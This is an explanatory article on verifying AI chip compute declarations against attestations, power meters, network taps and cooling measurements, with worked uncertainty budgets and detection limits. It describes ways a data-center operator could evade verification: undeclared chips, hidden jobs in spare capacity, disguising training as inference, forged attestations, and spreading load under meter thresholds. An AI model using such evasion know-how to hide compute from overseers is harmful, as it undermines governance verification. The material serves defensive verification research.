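# Checking AI chip attestations against power, network and heat measurements in data centers

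## What is compared: declarations, chip attestations and physical measurements

In compute verification, an outsider checks what work a data center's AI chips did. The data center's operator makes a declaration of which chips it has and what they did. The verifier, which may be a regulator, a treaty body or a rival government, does not assume that the declaration is true. Attestations, which are statements that a chip signs with a cryptographic key held in its own hardware, can partly support the declaration. The verifier can then compare the declaration and the attestations with readings from electricity meters, taps on the network cables and sensors in the cooling system, none of which the operator controls. If the declared work should draw 8 megawatts and the meter reads 9, the extra megawatt is a discrepancy that the operator needs to explain.

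Comparing developers' declarations with chip attestations and physical measurements is still mostly a research proposal. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) states that the EU, the United States and the UK have all relied on developers' self-reported compute figures, and that none has an independent technical way to check them.

### The rule and its units

The rule usually sets a threshold on the computation that goes into one AI model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is a single addition or multiplication of numbers in the format computers use for fractions. Most of these operations run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many of them in parallel. Training is the long computation that sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests.

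Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as a systemic risk, and its developer has extra duties. A US executive order, revoked in January 2025, required reports on training runs above 10^26 operations. Some proposals would also restrict the kind of work chips may do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would let chips keep running existing AI services but ban their use for large-scale training. It lists declarations of chip workloads as one way to check compliance.

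Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, gives the 16-bit peak of NVIDIA's H100, a common data-center GPU, as 10^15 operations a second. At that rate, ten thousand H100s would take about 116 days to complete a run of 10^26 operations. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put a facility with that many chips at roughly 10 megawatts, so the run would use about 28 gigawatt-hours.

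Real chips run below their theoretical peak, and the share of that peak they achieve is called utilisation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the code. At 40% the same run takes 290 days. A reading in megawatts therefore doesn't translate directly into a count of operations, which accounts for much of the subject's difficulty.

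### What a chip's signature establishes

NVIDIA describes attestation as cryptographic proof that a GPU is genuine and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip. In outline, the manufacturer fuses a secret key into each GPU, and when a checker asks for evidence, the chip returns signed measurements of its own state. According to NVIDIA, these cover the hardware configuration, the firmware, the state at start-up and during operation, the small programs that the driver loads onto the chip, and some signed proprietary data. The checker compares the measurements with reference values from NVIDIA (Intel's documentation uses the term "golden measurements"). The checker also sends a nonce, a fresh random number that the signed reply must include, so an old recorded reply fails. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* includes a field for this test.

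The list contains no log of jobs or count of operations. It may also leave out some of the software closest to the chip. According to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, attestation does not directly check the kernel driver, which the operating system uses to communicate with the GPU. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes similar attestation for switches and network cards, which also covers hardware and firmware.

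Confidential computing provides more direct evidence of what a processor is running. It seals off part of the processor so that the machine's owner cannot look inside, and lets a third party confirm which code runs there. In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne (2025) proposed combining such tools with tamper-evident cameras and verifiable access controls to produce proofs about a whole data center. Aarne called the existing tools a patchwork that still needed research and standards.

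Attestation is different from telemetry, the readings of power, clock speed and utilisation that a chip reports through software. In NVIDIA's fleet-monitoring service, the telemetry comes from a software agent that the customer installs, while attestation is a separate check on the integrity of the GPU. An operator who wanted to cheat would be the customer installing that agent.

A verifier would ideally have a signed log of activity, but so far such logs have only been proposed. The H100 has counters for operations and memory traffic, but engineers designed them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest basis for metering against a determined cheat. Ansari says tamper-resistant metering on the chip still needs research and development, and cites an estimate that this would take leading chip firms 18 months to 4 years, with 4 more years before enough of the new chips are in use.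 Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) likewise write in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that attested monitoring firmware does not yet exist.

Even perfect logs can't show that an operator has declared every chip, because each signature covers only the chip that made it. If 5,000 chips sign truthful logs and the operator runs another chip without declaring it, the 5,000 signatures remain valid. Today's attestations also don't rule out forbidden jobs, because genuine firmware can run them as well as permitted ones. A cap applies to the operator's total computing, so the verifier needs a total from a source that doesn't depend on the operator declaring every chip.

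### Four ways to cheat

The operator can install undeclared chips, which the verifier never asks for a signature because it doesn't know about them. These chips still draw power and give off heat, and if they work together they exchange data. To measure their power use, the meter has to be on the cable that supplies them. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors may have to look for hidden power lines and unmetered backup generators.

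Koopmanschap and Barten treat chips in a building the verifier doesn't know about as a separate problem. They cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. Instruments in a declared data center give no information about those chips.

An operator can also declare a chip's work accurately but leave out a hidden job that runs in the remaining capacity. Ordinary recomputation gives some cover for this. During training, chips often recompute intermediate results because storing them would take too much memory, so they perform more operations than the model strictly requires. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the example of a declared run of 10^25 FLOP for which the chips actually performed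 1.5 × 10^25. If a verifier allows for that margin, the operator could use it for a hidden job instead of recomputation.

An operator can also declare inference but use the declared chips to train a model. Under a rule that restricts only training, this is a violation even if the number of operations matches the declaration. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) frames the case as a choice between two hypotheses, that the facility runs its declared workload or that it has replaced inference with a training run. If total energy also matches, the evidence has to come from the pattern of power readings over time or from the network. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses the pattern over time on an NVIDIA H200, with training episodes hidden inside declared inference.

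Finally, the chip reports can be false or old. The nonce stops simple replay of an attestation, but not forgery by an operator who has extracted the signing key. Scher and Thiergart raise this danger for chips that report their own location, and it applies to any signed report. Shavit takes it as generally accepted among hardware security specialists that unlimited physical access to a chip, which the operator has, can defeat its attestation. He proposes physical inspection, since most such attacks damage the chip in ways that are hard to hide. Outside instruments can expose a false report only if it implies different power, traffic or heat from the truth, as when a supposedly idle chip draws close to full power.

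### Power, traffic and heat

Every operation costs energy, because transistors have to switch. Kimpson and colleagues write the power of a machine as

P = r × F + P₀

where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy per operation and P₀ is everything else, such as idle draw, cooling and data transfer. A meter gives P. The verifier wants F, and r is under the operator's influence: it changes with the number format, the voltage and even the values being multiplied. For an older generation of chips, component figures that Kimpson and colleagues cite run from 0.03 to 100 picojoules per operation, depending on the format and on where the data sits. How large a discrepancy has to be before it means anything depends on how well the verifier can pin down r and P₀.

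A meter also cannot confirm that the declared work ran, since the same energy could have been used for something else. Kimpson and colleagues assume that it ran and leave confirmation to other methods, such as re-execution, in which the verifier repeats some of the declared work on trusted hardware and compares the results.

The second physical fact is that cooperating chips exchange data. A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so developers divide the weights among many chips. Large-scale training also combines weight updates from chips working on different batches of data, which requires fast links among thousands of chips. Scher and Thiergart estimate that efficient inference needs close connections among only dozens to low hundreds of chips, with little more than text passing between groups. A tap on the cables between groups should therefore show far more traffic during ordinary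 training than during inference. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that enters or leaves a cluster as raw evidence, though undeclared chips are outside its scope. How long this difference in traffic will last is uncertain. Ansari reports that startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (roughly, weights) across continents over ordinary internet connections.

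A chip stores almost none of the electricity it takes in, so nearly all of that energy leaves as heat in the cooling air or water. Measuring the heat therefore gives a second estimate of energy use, alongside the power meter's. This is most useful when the power reading is wrong, for example when a server on a concealed cable bypasses the meter but still warms the room. Baker and colleagues suggest using heat emissions and cooling equipment as a sanity check on the power reading, but do not work out how accurate the check would be.

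None of these measurements passes through the operator's chips or software. Kimpson and colleagues cite this as the main advantage, along with the possibility of adding such sensors to existing data centers.

### From chip logs to compute accounting

In Shavit's 2023 design, the chip's firmware saves a copy of the weights in the chip's memory at random moments and computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that practically no other data would produce. The chip either stores the hash or signs it and sends it to a server the verifier trusts. The operator keeps a record of each training run and later has to show that the recorded run would have produced the saved weights. Inspectors visit a random sample of chips.

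Shavit calculated that a 90% chance of catching a 10^25 FLOP training run within 30 days of its end would take about 232,000 inspections a year, assuming 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector did 1,000 inspections a year, that would take 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the number of nuclear inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency. None of this existed as a working system. How to prove that a training record is genuine was an open problem, and so was telling training apart from other heavy computing such as climate models, which meant exempting some chips from logging.

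Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) proposed measuring the energy that reaches a data center and converting it into an approximate number of FLOP, one of ten methods listed in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. They cited a precedent from economics, where researchers compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption and found reason to suspect exaggeration. They gave no error margin for the conversion and expected that coarse measurements might catch only large violations. They also noted that masking consumption or locating a data center inside a power plant could defeat the measurements.

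Later in 2024, Scher and Thiergart proposed checking an operator's declaration partly with outside measurements. The operator keeps a registry of what its chips did, the verifier confirms as much of it as possible, and the operator then argues that the remaining unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation. For work that the verifier cannot re-run, they suggested a signature check. An inspector reads the code once while instruments record its power draw and traffic, and afterwards the verifier only compares new readings with that recording. They acknowledged that a state could probably accept 20% slower training to make it resemble inference, and that nobody knew how stable the signatures would be over time.

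Baker and colleagues gave the accounting its fullest form in Appendix A.6 of their 2025 report, which offers three methods. One counts active chip-hours and asks how many of them the declared work explains:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed utilisation)

Suppose an operator declares 10^25 operations on H100s. Each chip can perform at most 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour. At an assumed utilisation of 50%, which Baker and colleagues describe as commonly achieved in training, the declared work would take about 5.6 million chip-hours. If the measurements indicate 8 million, the extra 2.4 million could perform more than 4 × 10^24 further operations. But an honest operator whose code reached only 35% utilisation would need 7.9 million chip-hours for the declared work alone, so the measurements would be nearly the same. Baker and colleagues want the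 assumed utilisation set high, so that operators cannot gain hidden capacity by running more efficient code than the verifier assumed. They accept that the verifier may then have to help honest operators reach that level.

Another of their methods estimates operations by multiplying measured energy by the operations a chip performs per joule. It then limits how many hardware operations the operator may claim for each operation the model requires. This avoids guessing at utilisation but needs a reliable value for operations per joule, which changes with clock speed, temperature, number format and wear. The remaining method counts only chip-hours whose power or traffic pattern fits the declared work. It fails if someone can compress a job into fewer hours while keeping its pattern.

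The appendix contains no trial of any of the three. Baker and colleagues say that the sensors, the tamper-proof enclosures and the models for predicting a workload's power still need to be developed. As of April 2026, Ansari knew of no published study that gave a false-positive rate for detecting training from power measurements. Experiments on this appeared later that year.

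## Predicting the power reading and judging the difference

To judge a meter reading, the verifier has to predict what the meter would show if the declaration were true. In the equation P = r × F + P₀, the term P₀ covers a lot of equipment, so the prediction for a real building is a sum of many entries. Suppose a hypothetical facility has 16,000 H100s in 2,000 servers of eight, and its operator declares a single training run that uses all of them. The largest entries in the sum come from measurements of real servers.

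### Adding up the prediction

The attestations establish the number and model of the chips, and each chip draws some power even when idle. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) reports 72.5 watts for an idle H100, read from the chip's own sensor. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports 1.86 kilowatts for an idle server with eight H100s, measured at the rack's power distribution unit, an industrial power strip. Eight GPUs at 72.5 watts would account for 0.58 kilowatts of that, and the rest goes to the CPUs (the server's general-purpose processors), memory, fans and network cards. Two thousand such servers would draw 3.7 megawatts at idle.

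The next step is to add the power used by the declared operations. When Latif and colleagues trained a language model with 13 billion parameters on the same server, the server's median draw was 7.92 kilowatts, or 6.06 kilowatts above idle. If the declared run loads its servers as heavily, it adds 12.1 megawatts to the predicted reading.

The verifier could not have predicted that figure from the number of operations alone. Latif and colleagues also trained an image classifier twice, for 200 passes through the same data, changing only the batch size, which is how many images the server processes between updates of the weights. With batches of 512 images, the server drew 4.68 kilowatts and used 123 kilowatt-hours. With batches of 4,096, it drew 6.26 kilowatts but finished in about a fifth of the time and used 30 kilowatt-hours. Both runs needed roughly the same arithmetic, so most of the extra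 energy in the first must have gone on keeping the server powered while its GPUs waited for work. A useful declaration therefore has to include settings such as the batch size and number format, as well as the power limit, because an operator may run chips below their maximum. Meta, for example, planned a site for 83,000 of NVIDIA's newer GB200 chips and calculated that capping each at 80% of its maximum power would get the most work out of a fixed supply of power (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026, *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*).

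The verifier can use a software model to predict the power draw of work that nobody has metered. *EnergAIzer* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) estimates how busy each part of a GPU will be during a job and calculates the GPU's power from that activity, the voltage and the clock frequency. Its average error was 8% on NVIDIA's Ampere generation, 7% on the H100 and 13% on the Lovelace generation. Older models, which need hours of simulation or a profiling run on the actual chip, have errors of 6% to 13%. Power is hard to predict partly because running time is a poor guide to it. In one test, two matrix multiplications that took about the same time drew 54 and 150 watts, because one occupied many more of the chip's cores.

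Scaling up the power measured on a few trusted servers running a sample of the declared job should give a more accurate prediction. Vercellino and colleagues found that, in both training jobs they tested, average power rose in proportion to the number of servers, though they used at most 16 servers with four H100s each.

If the verifier has figures only for the chips, the rest of the server needs its own entries. *A Digital Twin Framework for Liquid-cooled Supercomputers as Demonstrated at Exascale* (2024) gives the sum for one server of Frontier, a US supercomputer:

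P(server) = P(CPU) + 4 × P(GPU) + 4 × P(network card) + P(memory) + 2 × P(drive)

The prediction uses constants of 74 watts for memory, 20 for network cards and 15 for drives. The CPU and GPU figures vary between idle and peak depending on how busy the chips are. At full load the total is 2,704 watts, of which the GPUs draw 2,240.

The power used by network switches varies more from one machine to another. Frontier's 32 switches per rack add 8 kilowatts, or about 63 watts per server. *Understanding Power and Energy Utilization in Large Scale Production Physics Simulation Codes* (2022) reports 15 watts per server on Sierra, an older US machine, based on an extra meter on one rack's switches. Neither figure transfers easily to an AI cluster, so the example assumes 0.8 megawatts for switches, storage and supporting servers.

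All this equipment draws power through converters that lose energy as heat. Mughees, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*, put the losses at 2–3% in the site's distribution system, 2–4% in the uninterruptible power supply (the battery system that bridges outages), 4–6% in the power supply units that feed the servers and 8–12% in the voltage regulators beside the chips. Latif and colleagues metered their server upstream of its power supplies, so their readings already include the losses in the power supplies and regulators. The prediction therefore needs to add only the distribution and battery system losses, about 1 megawatt at mid-range values. Mughees and colleagues warn against counting a loss twice, which is easy to do when the figures come from different points in the chain.

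The last entry is cooling. Operators usually express a site's overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the energy the whole facility uses divided by the energy that reaches its computing equipment. Mughees and colleagues assume a PUE of 1.1 to 1.2. An assumed 2.4 megawatts of cooling brings the example's PUE to 1.2 and the predicted reading to 20 megawatts.

| Entry | Megawatts | Basis |
|---|---|---|
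| 2,000 idle servers | 3.7 | Measured by Latif and colleagues |
| Declared training, above idle | 12.1 | Measured by Latif and colleagues |
| Switches, storage, supporting servers | 0.8 | Assumed |
| Distribution and battery losses | 1.0 | Mid-range, Mughees and colleagues |
| Cooling | 2.4 | Assumed, for a PUE of 1.2 |
| Predicted reading | 20.0 | |

The total works out to 1.25 kilowatts per GPU. This is at least plausible, since Koopmanschap and Barten allow about 1 kilowatt per H100 and Meta's 150-megawatt site has 1.8 kilowatts for each of its more powerful chips.

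### Scaling measured jobs up to a building

Vercellino and colleagues used a similar method to simulate whole facilities. On a supercomputer at the National Laboratory of the Rockies in the United States, they recorded GPU and CPU power ten times a second during three workloads: fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter language model, training an image generator, and running inference with a 70-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on additional data. They then simulated a year of operation by assigning these recordings to servers minute by minute. The simulation covered a 10-megawatt site with about 2,840 servers for training and fine-tuning, and a 1-megawatt site with 284 servers for inference.

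Each site's rating is based on its servers' rated power, which is 3.52 kilowatts for four GPUs and two CPUs at their maximum. Even with every server occupied, the training site never drew more than about 7.3 megawatts, 73% of its rating. It averaged 5.9 megawatts over the year, with 80% of its servers occupied on average. The inference site peaked at 80% of its rating. Latif and colleagues measured a similar gap on a server that NVIDIA rates at 10.2 kilowatts. It reached 8.48 kilowatts in a stress test that loaded its GPUs, CPUs and memory together.

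A verifier who predicts from rated power therefore overestimates the power draw. At 10.2 kilowatts for each of the 2,000 servers in the example, the prediction would be 4.6 megawatts too high, and the operator could run undeclared equipment drawing that much power without the meter reading exceeding the prediction.

The simulation shows how to build a prediction but doesn't test its accuracy, because it had no facility meter readings to compare against. It also leaves out cooling and distribution losses. A comparison with real meters has to come from an older kind of machine, such as ARCHER2, the UK's national supercomputer, which runs on CPUs. The values for its loaded cabinets add up to 3,400 kilowatts, but over about five months the cabinets averaged 3,220, or 5% less. *Emissions and energy efficiency on large-scale high performance computing facilities* (2023) attributes the difference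 partly to short gaps between jobs and partly to variation in how much power each program draws. So a simple sum was 5% off even for a publicly run machine that was over 90% busy and whose operators had nothing to hide.

### The discrepancy and its direction

The discrepancy is the meter reading minus the prediction. It is zero when the operator is honest and the prediction is perfect. Hidden work can only raise it, so the verifier uses a one-sided test, which triggers an alarm only when the discrepancy is large and positive. Because unexpectedly low readings don't trigger alarms, the threshold can be lower for the same false-alarm rate.

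How much a hidden job raises the discrepancy depends on where it runs. A job on an undeclared server adds that server's full 7.92 kilowatts. The same job on a declared server that should be idle adds only 6.06 kilowatts, because the prediction already includes that server's idle draw.

A power reading below the prediction doesn't rule out undeclared work. The operator can make room for such work by declaring more work than the chips performed, which raises the prediction, or by using less energy per operation than the verifier assumed. If readings stay below the prediction for weeks, the verifier should find the reason and correct the prediction, since the operator could otherwise use the gap to hide undeclared work.

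Comparisons over short intervals are unreliable because power fluctuates. While 16 servers trained the image generator, their combined power swung between about 12 and 48 kilowatts. The size of the fluctuations also depends on the mix of work. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (Majumder, Yu and Xie, 2026) simulated a data center that shares its GPUs between inference and queued jobs, and found that a mixture often fluctuated less than either kind of work alone. A verifier who set the noise level from a month of pure inference could therefore misjudge it the next month if the mix changed. Comparing energy over days removes most of this variation, provided the declaration covers the same days.

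### Chip-reported power against a meter on the same feed

The energy of the declared operations is the hardest entry to predict, but the verifier can avoid predicting it by using telemetry. The verifier meters the cable that feeds a group of racks and adds up the power that every attested GPU on that cable reports. The meter reading should match this sum after an allowance for other equipment and conversion losses. An undeclared GPU raises the meter reading but not the reported sum.

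A hidden job on a declared GPU raises both totals equally, so comparing them can't reveal it. Telemetry also passes through the operator's software, so the operator could falsify it. An operator with undeclared chips would want to overstate the declared chips' power draw to hide the extra consumption. The verifier would have to check the reported power against the declared work or against the maximum that type of chip can draw.

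Sensors that nobody has tampered with also have errors. In *Part-time Power Measurements*, Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) wired a separate meter between the power supply and the card for about 20 NVIDIA GPUs. NVIDIA's documentation gave an accuracy of 5 watts, but the measured errors grew with the load. In most cases they stayed within 5%, which would be 35 watts on a 700-watt H100. Each card's error was very stable. On one card, the sensor readings plotted against the meter readings formed an almost perfectly straight line with the wrong slope.

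In the mode that reports instantaneous power, the A100 and H100 measure for only 25 milliseconds out of every 100. When Yang and colleagues gave an A100 a load that switched on and off in step with this cycle, the energy estimates had a standard deviation of up to 30%. But each sensor's cycle starts when its machine boots, so most of this variation should cancel out across thousands of chips.

Logging software can add further error. Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*, connected a calibrated laboratory meter to a server with four H100s and trained 500 small models on it. When they read the GPU sensor through NVIDIA's command-line tool, 39% of the passes through the training data had ten samples or fewer, and the correlation with the meter for single passes was only 0.64. In a follow-up test that read the sensor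 through the underlying software library, the correlation was 0.99. Both methods reached 0.99 over whole training runs, which is another reason to prefer long comparisons.

The bigger uncertainty is the power that the chip sensors don't cover. Kocher and colleagues' meter showed the idle server drawing 783 watts more than the GPU, CPU and memory readings combined. Under a heavy CPU and memory load, the gap grew to 941 watts. The example would need 4,000 servers of this size to house its GPUs, so an error of 158 watts per server, the difference between those two figures, would total 0.63 megawatts. Calibrating against the meter reduced the largest error in estimating the server's energy from 10.3%, using the built-in assumptions of a popular carbon-tracking tool, to 8.9%. The error fell to 6.6% when the researchers also had an estimate of the expected load.

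Power readings also depend on where each sensor sits in the electrical chain. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) notes that the server-level counters in such machines read slightly higher than the sensors on the chips, because they measure before the final voltage conversion. On Frontier, they also include the network cards, which the counters for single GPUs leave out. On Sierra, the servers' own energy readings were about 15% lower than those of the wall meters, a gap that *Understanding Power and Energy Utilization in Large Scale Production Physics Simulation Codes* attributes to power supplies and other losses. At Meta, by contrast, Ardestani and colleagues report that the power supply units in the racks consistently overestimate consumption, so the company corrects their readings with sensors on the panels that feed groups of racks.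 If a verifier summed the uncorrected readings, the surplus could mask the power drawn by undeclared chips.

The verifier could measure a steady 15% gap between predicted and measured power once and allow for it afterwards. But if undeclared chips are already running during that measurement, their power becomes part of the allowance, so inspectors would first have to search the racks and trace the cables on that feed.

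### The uncertainty budget

An uncertainty budget lists the error in each entry and how the errors combine. The main distinction is between random errors, which differ from chip to chip or hour to hour, and systematic errors, which push every reading the same way. If n independent readings each have a random error of the same size, the relative error of their sum shrinks by a factor of √n. The relative systematic error stays the same however many chips or days the verifier adds.

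Differences between individual chips add little error to the predicted total because they mostly average out. Vercellino and colleagues measured 64.1 watts per idle CPU socket, with a standard deviation of 4.8 watts, or 7%. For the 4,000 sockets in the example, two per server, the standard deviation of the total is about 0.3 kilowatts out of 256. GPU sensor errors also average out if they are independent. With an assumed standard deviation of 2.5% per sensor, the sum over 16,000 sensors has a standard deviation of 0.02%. Yang and colleagues caution that such averaging is not guaranteed. It would fail if the measuring resistors in a shipment of cards all erred in the same direction.

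| Source of error | Size | Does it average out? |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory meter | 0.07% of the reading plus 0.04% of the range (Kocher and colleagues) | No |
| GPU's own power reading | About 5% per card (Yang and colleagues) | Over many cards, if independent |
| Idle CPU draw | 64.1 ± 4.8 watts per socket (Vercellino and colleagues) | Over many sockets |
| Modelled GPU power | 7–13%, depending on generation (Lee and colleagues) | Not if all chips run one job |
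| Rated power in place of measured | 20% above the highest reading (Latif and colleagues) | No |
| Distribution and battery losses | 4–7% in all, known only as a range (Mughees and colleagues) | No |
| Cooling and other overhead | 9–17% of site energy at a PUE of 1.1–1.2 (Mughees and colleagues) | No, and it changes with the season |

The meter itself adds little error. Part of that error is a fixed percentage of the measuring range, so the relative error grows at light loads, but the laboratory instrument is still accurate to within 0.23% at a quarter of its range. The example assumes an error of 0.5% for the billing-grade meter at a large site's grid connection.

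A power model's average error understates the problem, because when 16,000 GPUs all run the same training job, a mistake in predicting that job's power repeats on every GPU. Vercellino and colleagues recorded roughly 670 watts per GPU in a stress test. At that power, the GPUs account for just over half of the 20 megawatts, so a 7% error in their power would shift the whole prediction by nearly 4%.

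The power used for cooling changes with the weather. Meta plans each of its main switchboards, which receive grid power after voltage conversion, for 2.7 megawatts of computing equipment and 0.3 megawatts of cooling and other mechanical systems. Ardestani and colleagues plotted the daily peaks of mechanical power on one switchboard for the first ten months of 2025. The peaks rose in summer and at times exceeded the planned level. In the example, a rise in PUE from 1.1 to 1.2 would add 1.7 megawatts with no change in the computing. A verifier who used the winter PUE all year would wrongly accuse an honest operator in July, while using the summer PUE would let an operator hide 1.7 megawatts of extra power use in January. The verifier can avoid both errors by metering the cooling equipment separately and subtracting its power, which also helps if heat is to be used as a second measurement of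 energy.

Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. If the meter contributes an error of 0.5% of the site's power, conversion losses 1%, cooling 2% and the servers' energy 2%, the total error is about 3%. All four values are assumptions, and they hold only if the verifier meters the cooling and has measured a sample of the declared job. With only a power model and a yearly average PUE, the error would be larger.

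### The detection limit

The detection limit follows from the total error in two steps. Call the standard error of the discrepancy s. At an honest site the discrepancy scatters around zero, and under the usual assumption of a bell-shaped distribution it exceeds 1.645 × s in 5% of cases. A verifier who accepts 5% false alarms therefore sets the alarm threshold at 1.645 × s. With a hidden load L, the discrepancy scatters around L instead. A load exactly at the threshold would escape half the time, because errors in the prediction are as likely to pull the discrepancy down as up. To miss a load only 5% of the time, the verifier needs L to lie another 1.645 × s above the threshold. In general,

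L = (z for false alarms + z for misses) × s

where z is the number of standard errors that corresponds to the accepted rate. For 5% and 5%, L is 3.29 × s.

In the assumed facility, s is 3% of 20 megawatts, or 0.6 megawatts. The alarm goes off at about 1 megawatt, and the detection limit is about 2. At 1.25 kilowatts each, 2 megawatts would supply 1,600 undeclared H100s. If each performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, which is 40% of its 16-bit peak, then in 90 days (7.8 million seconds) together they perform

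1,600 × 4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 5 × 10^24 operations.

That is half the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and an operator would pass it in about six months. If the hidden job runs on declared chips that should be idle, each chip adds less power to the discrepancy, so the limit rises to around 2,100 GPUs when scaled by the server measurements of Latif and colleagues.

Because the 3% error is systematic, a 5% false-alarm rate means that one honest site in twenty sets off the alarm and keeps setting it off every day until someone finds the fault in the prediction. Waiting also doesn't improve the odds of catching a cheat. If the prediction for a site is 3% too high this month, it will probably be too high next month, and the hidden operations accumulate in the meantime.

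### Gigawatt sites and submeters

The detection limit is a percentage of the site's power, but the legal thresholds are fixed numbers of operations. At a 1-gigawatt site, a 3% error gives a detection limit of about 99 megawatts, enough to power 79,000 GPUs. In 90 days, those GPUs would perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations, 25 times the EU threshold.

A hidden run of 10^26 operations in 90 days takes about 32,000 GPUs and 40 megawatts. Detecting it at a large site with the same error rates requires a total systematic error of at most 1.2%. A run of 10^25 operations takes 4 megawatts, which lowers the limit to 0.12%. Kocher and colleagues' laboratory meter exceeds that limit at a quarter of its range, even before adding uncertainty about cooling or the declared work. One meter at the grid connection therefore isn't accurate enough to detect the smaller run at those error rates.

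Submeters let a verifier compare predicted and measured power for each part of the site separately. At Meta's site, they could go on the main switchboards, rated at about 3 megawatts each, or on the panels that feed the racks directly, rated at up to 197.5 kilowatts. With a 3% error, the detection limit is 0.3 megawatts on a switchboard and about 20 kilowatts on a panel, which is roughly the power used by 20 GPUs with their share of a server. An operator could no longer put 1,600 undeclared chips in one hall and have their power go unnoticed in the site total. Panel meters also exclude the building's cooling plant and upstream losses, which alone would reduce the assumed error from 3% to about 2.5%. The switchboards feed cooling equipment too, so a verifier who meters there still has to measure the cooling power separately.

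Equipment for measuring a cluster's power already exists. *Green500* (2026) describes a cluster of 84 servers with four H100s each, whose engineers measured its power twice for a ranking of efficient supercomputers. They first used the power distribution units in all ten racks and later installed meters on the electrical rails above the racks. Both gave a reading every second. The cluster ran a standard benchmark during the measurements. A verifier could use such a run to calibrate the prediction, because the number of operations in it is fixed in advance.

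More meters also mean more chances of a false alarm. A gigawatt site would have about 333 switchboards of 3 megawatts each, and with a 5% false alarm rate per switchboard, around 17 would set off alarms at an honest site. To keep the rate at 5% across the whole site, the verifier has to raise the threshold on every meter, which raises the limit per switchboard from 0.3 to about 0.47 megawatts.

An operator could spread the hidden work thinly, so that every switchboard stays under its limit. The verifier can respond by adding up all the discrepancies, but how well this works depends on whether the errors are independent. If each switchboard's 3% error is independent of the others, the error of the sum falls to 3% ÷ √333, or 0.16%, and the limit for the whole gigawatt is about 5.4 megawatts. If the predictions also share an error of 1%, for example because they all use the same wrong energy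 figure for the declared job, the limit rises to 33 megawatts. Adding more meters doesn't reduce the shared error, but the verifier can reduce it by metering the declared job on trusted servers or by using meters from different makers with separate calibrations.

Comparing similar racks would cancel some shared errors, since two racks with the same hardware and declared work should draw the same power. But the hardware is rarely that uniform. Ardestani and colleagues found considerable imbalances between power delivery paths even with identical, steady workloads on similar racks, because each path feeds a different mix of GPU servers, network racks, storage and cooling devices. The verifier would therefore need an inventory of the equipment on every panel. The comparison would also miss a hidden load that the operator has spread evenly across the racks.

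## Using cooling load as a second energy measurement

Submeters miss any server on a cable that the verifier hasn't found, but the cooling system still has to remove that server's heat.

### The heat balance

A chip computes by charging and discharging the capacitances of its transistors and wires, and the resistance of the circuits turns that energy into heat. The results of the calculation carry away practically none of it, and the light leaving through fiber-optic cables carries a negligible amount compared with the kilowatts a server draws. Cooling engineers also treat heat output as roughly equal to electrical power. *ETCInfer* (2026), a method for scheduling inference jobs to save cooling energy, sets the heat output of a GPU board equal to its electrical draw. *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* (2026) uses a conversion factor of approximately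 1 from electrical power to heat.

In a liquid-cooled data center, water flows in cool and comes out warm. The heat it carries away is

Q = ṁ × c × ΔT

where Q is the heat flow in watts, ṁ is the mass of water passing each second, c is the specific heat (the energy that warms one kilogram by one degree, about 4,186 joules for water) and ΔT is the temperature rise. To remove 10 megawatts with a 10-degree rise, the system needs

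ṁ = 10,000,000 ÷ (4,186 × 10) ≈ 239 kilograms per second.

The verifier therefore needs a flow meter and two thermometers. Suppose the flow meter has an error of 1% and each thermometer has an independent error of 0.1 degrees. The error in the temperature difference is then √(0.1² + 0.1²), or 0.14 degrees, which is 1.4% of a 10-degree rise. Combining this with the flow error gives a total error of √(1² + 1.4²), or about 1.7%, which is 0.17 megawatts on a 10-megawatt load.

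The result depends heavily on the temperature rise, which the operator can change by adjusting the pumps.

| Temperature rise | Flow for 10 MW | Error from thermometers | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 degrees | 119 kg/s | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| 10 degrees | 239 kg/s | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| 5 degrees | 478 kg/s | 2.8% | 3.0% |
| 2 degrees | 1,194 kg/s | 7.1% | 7.1% |

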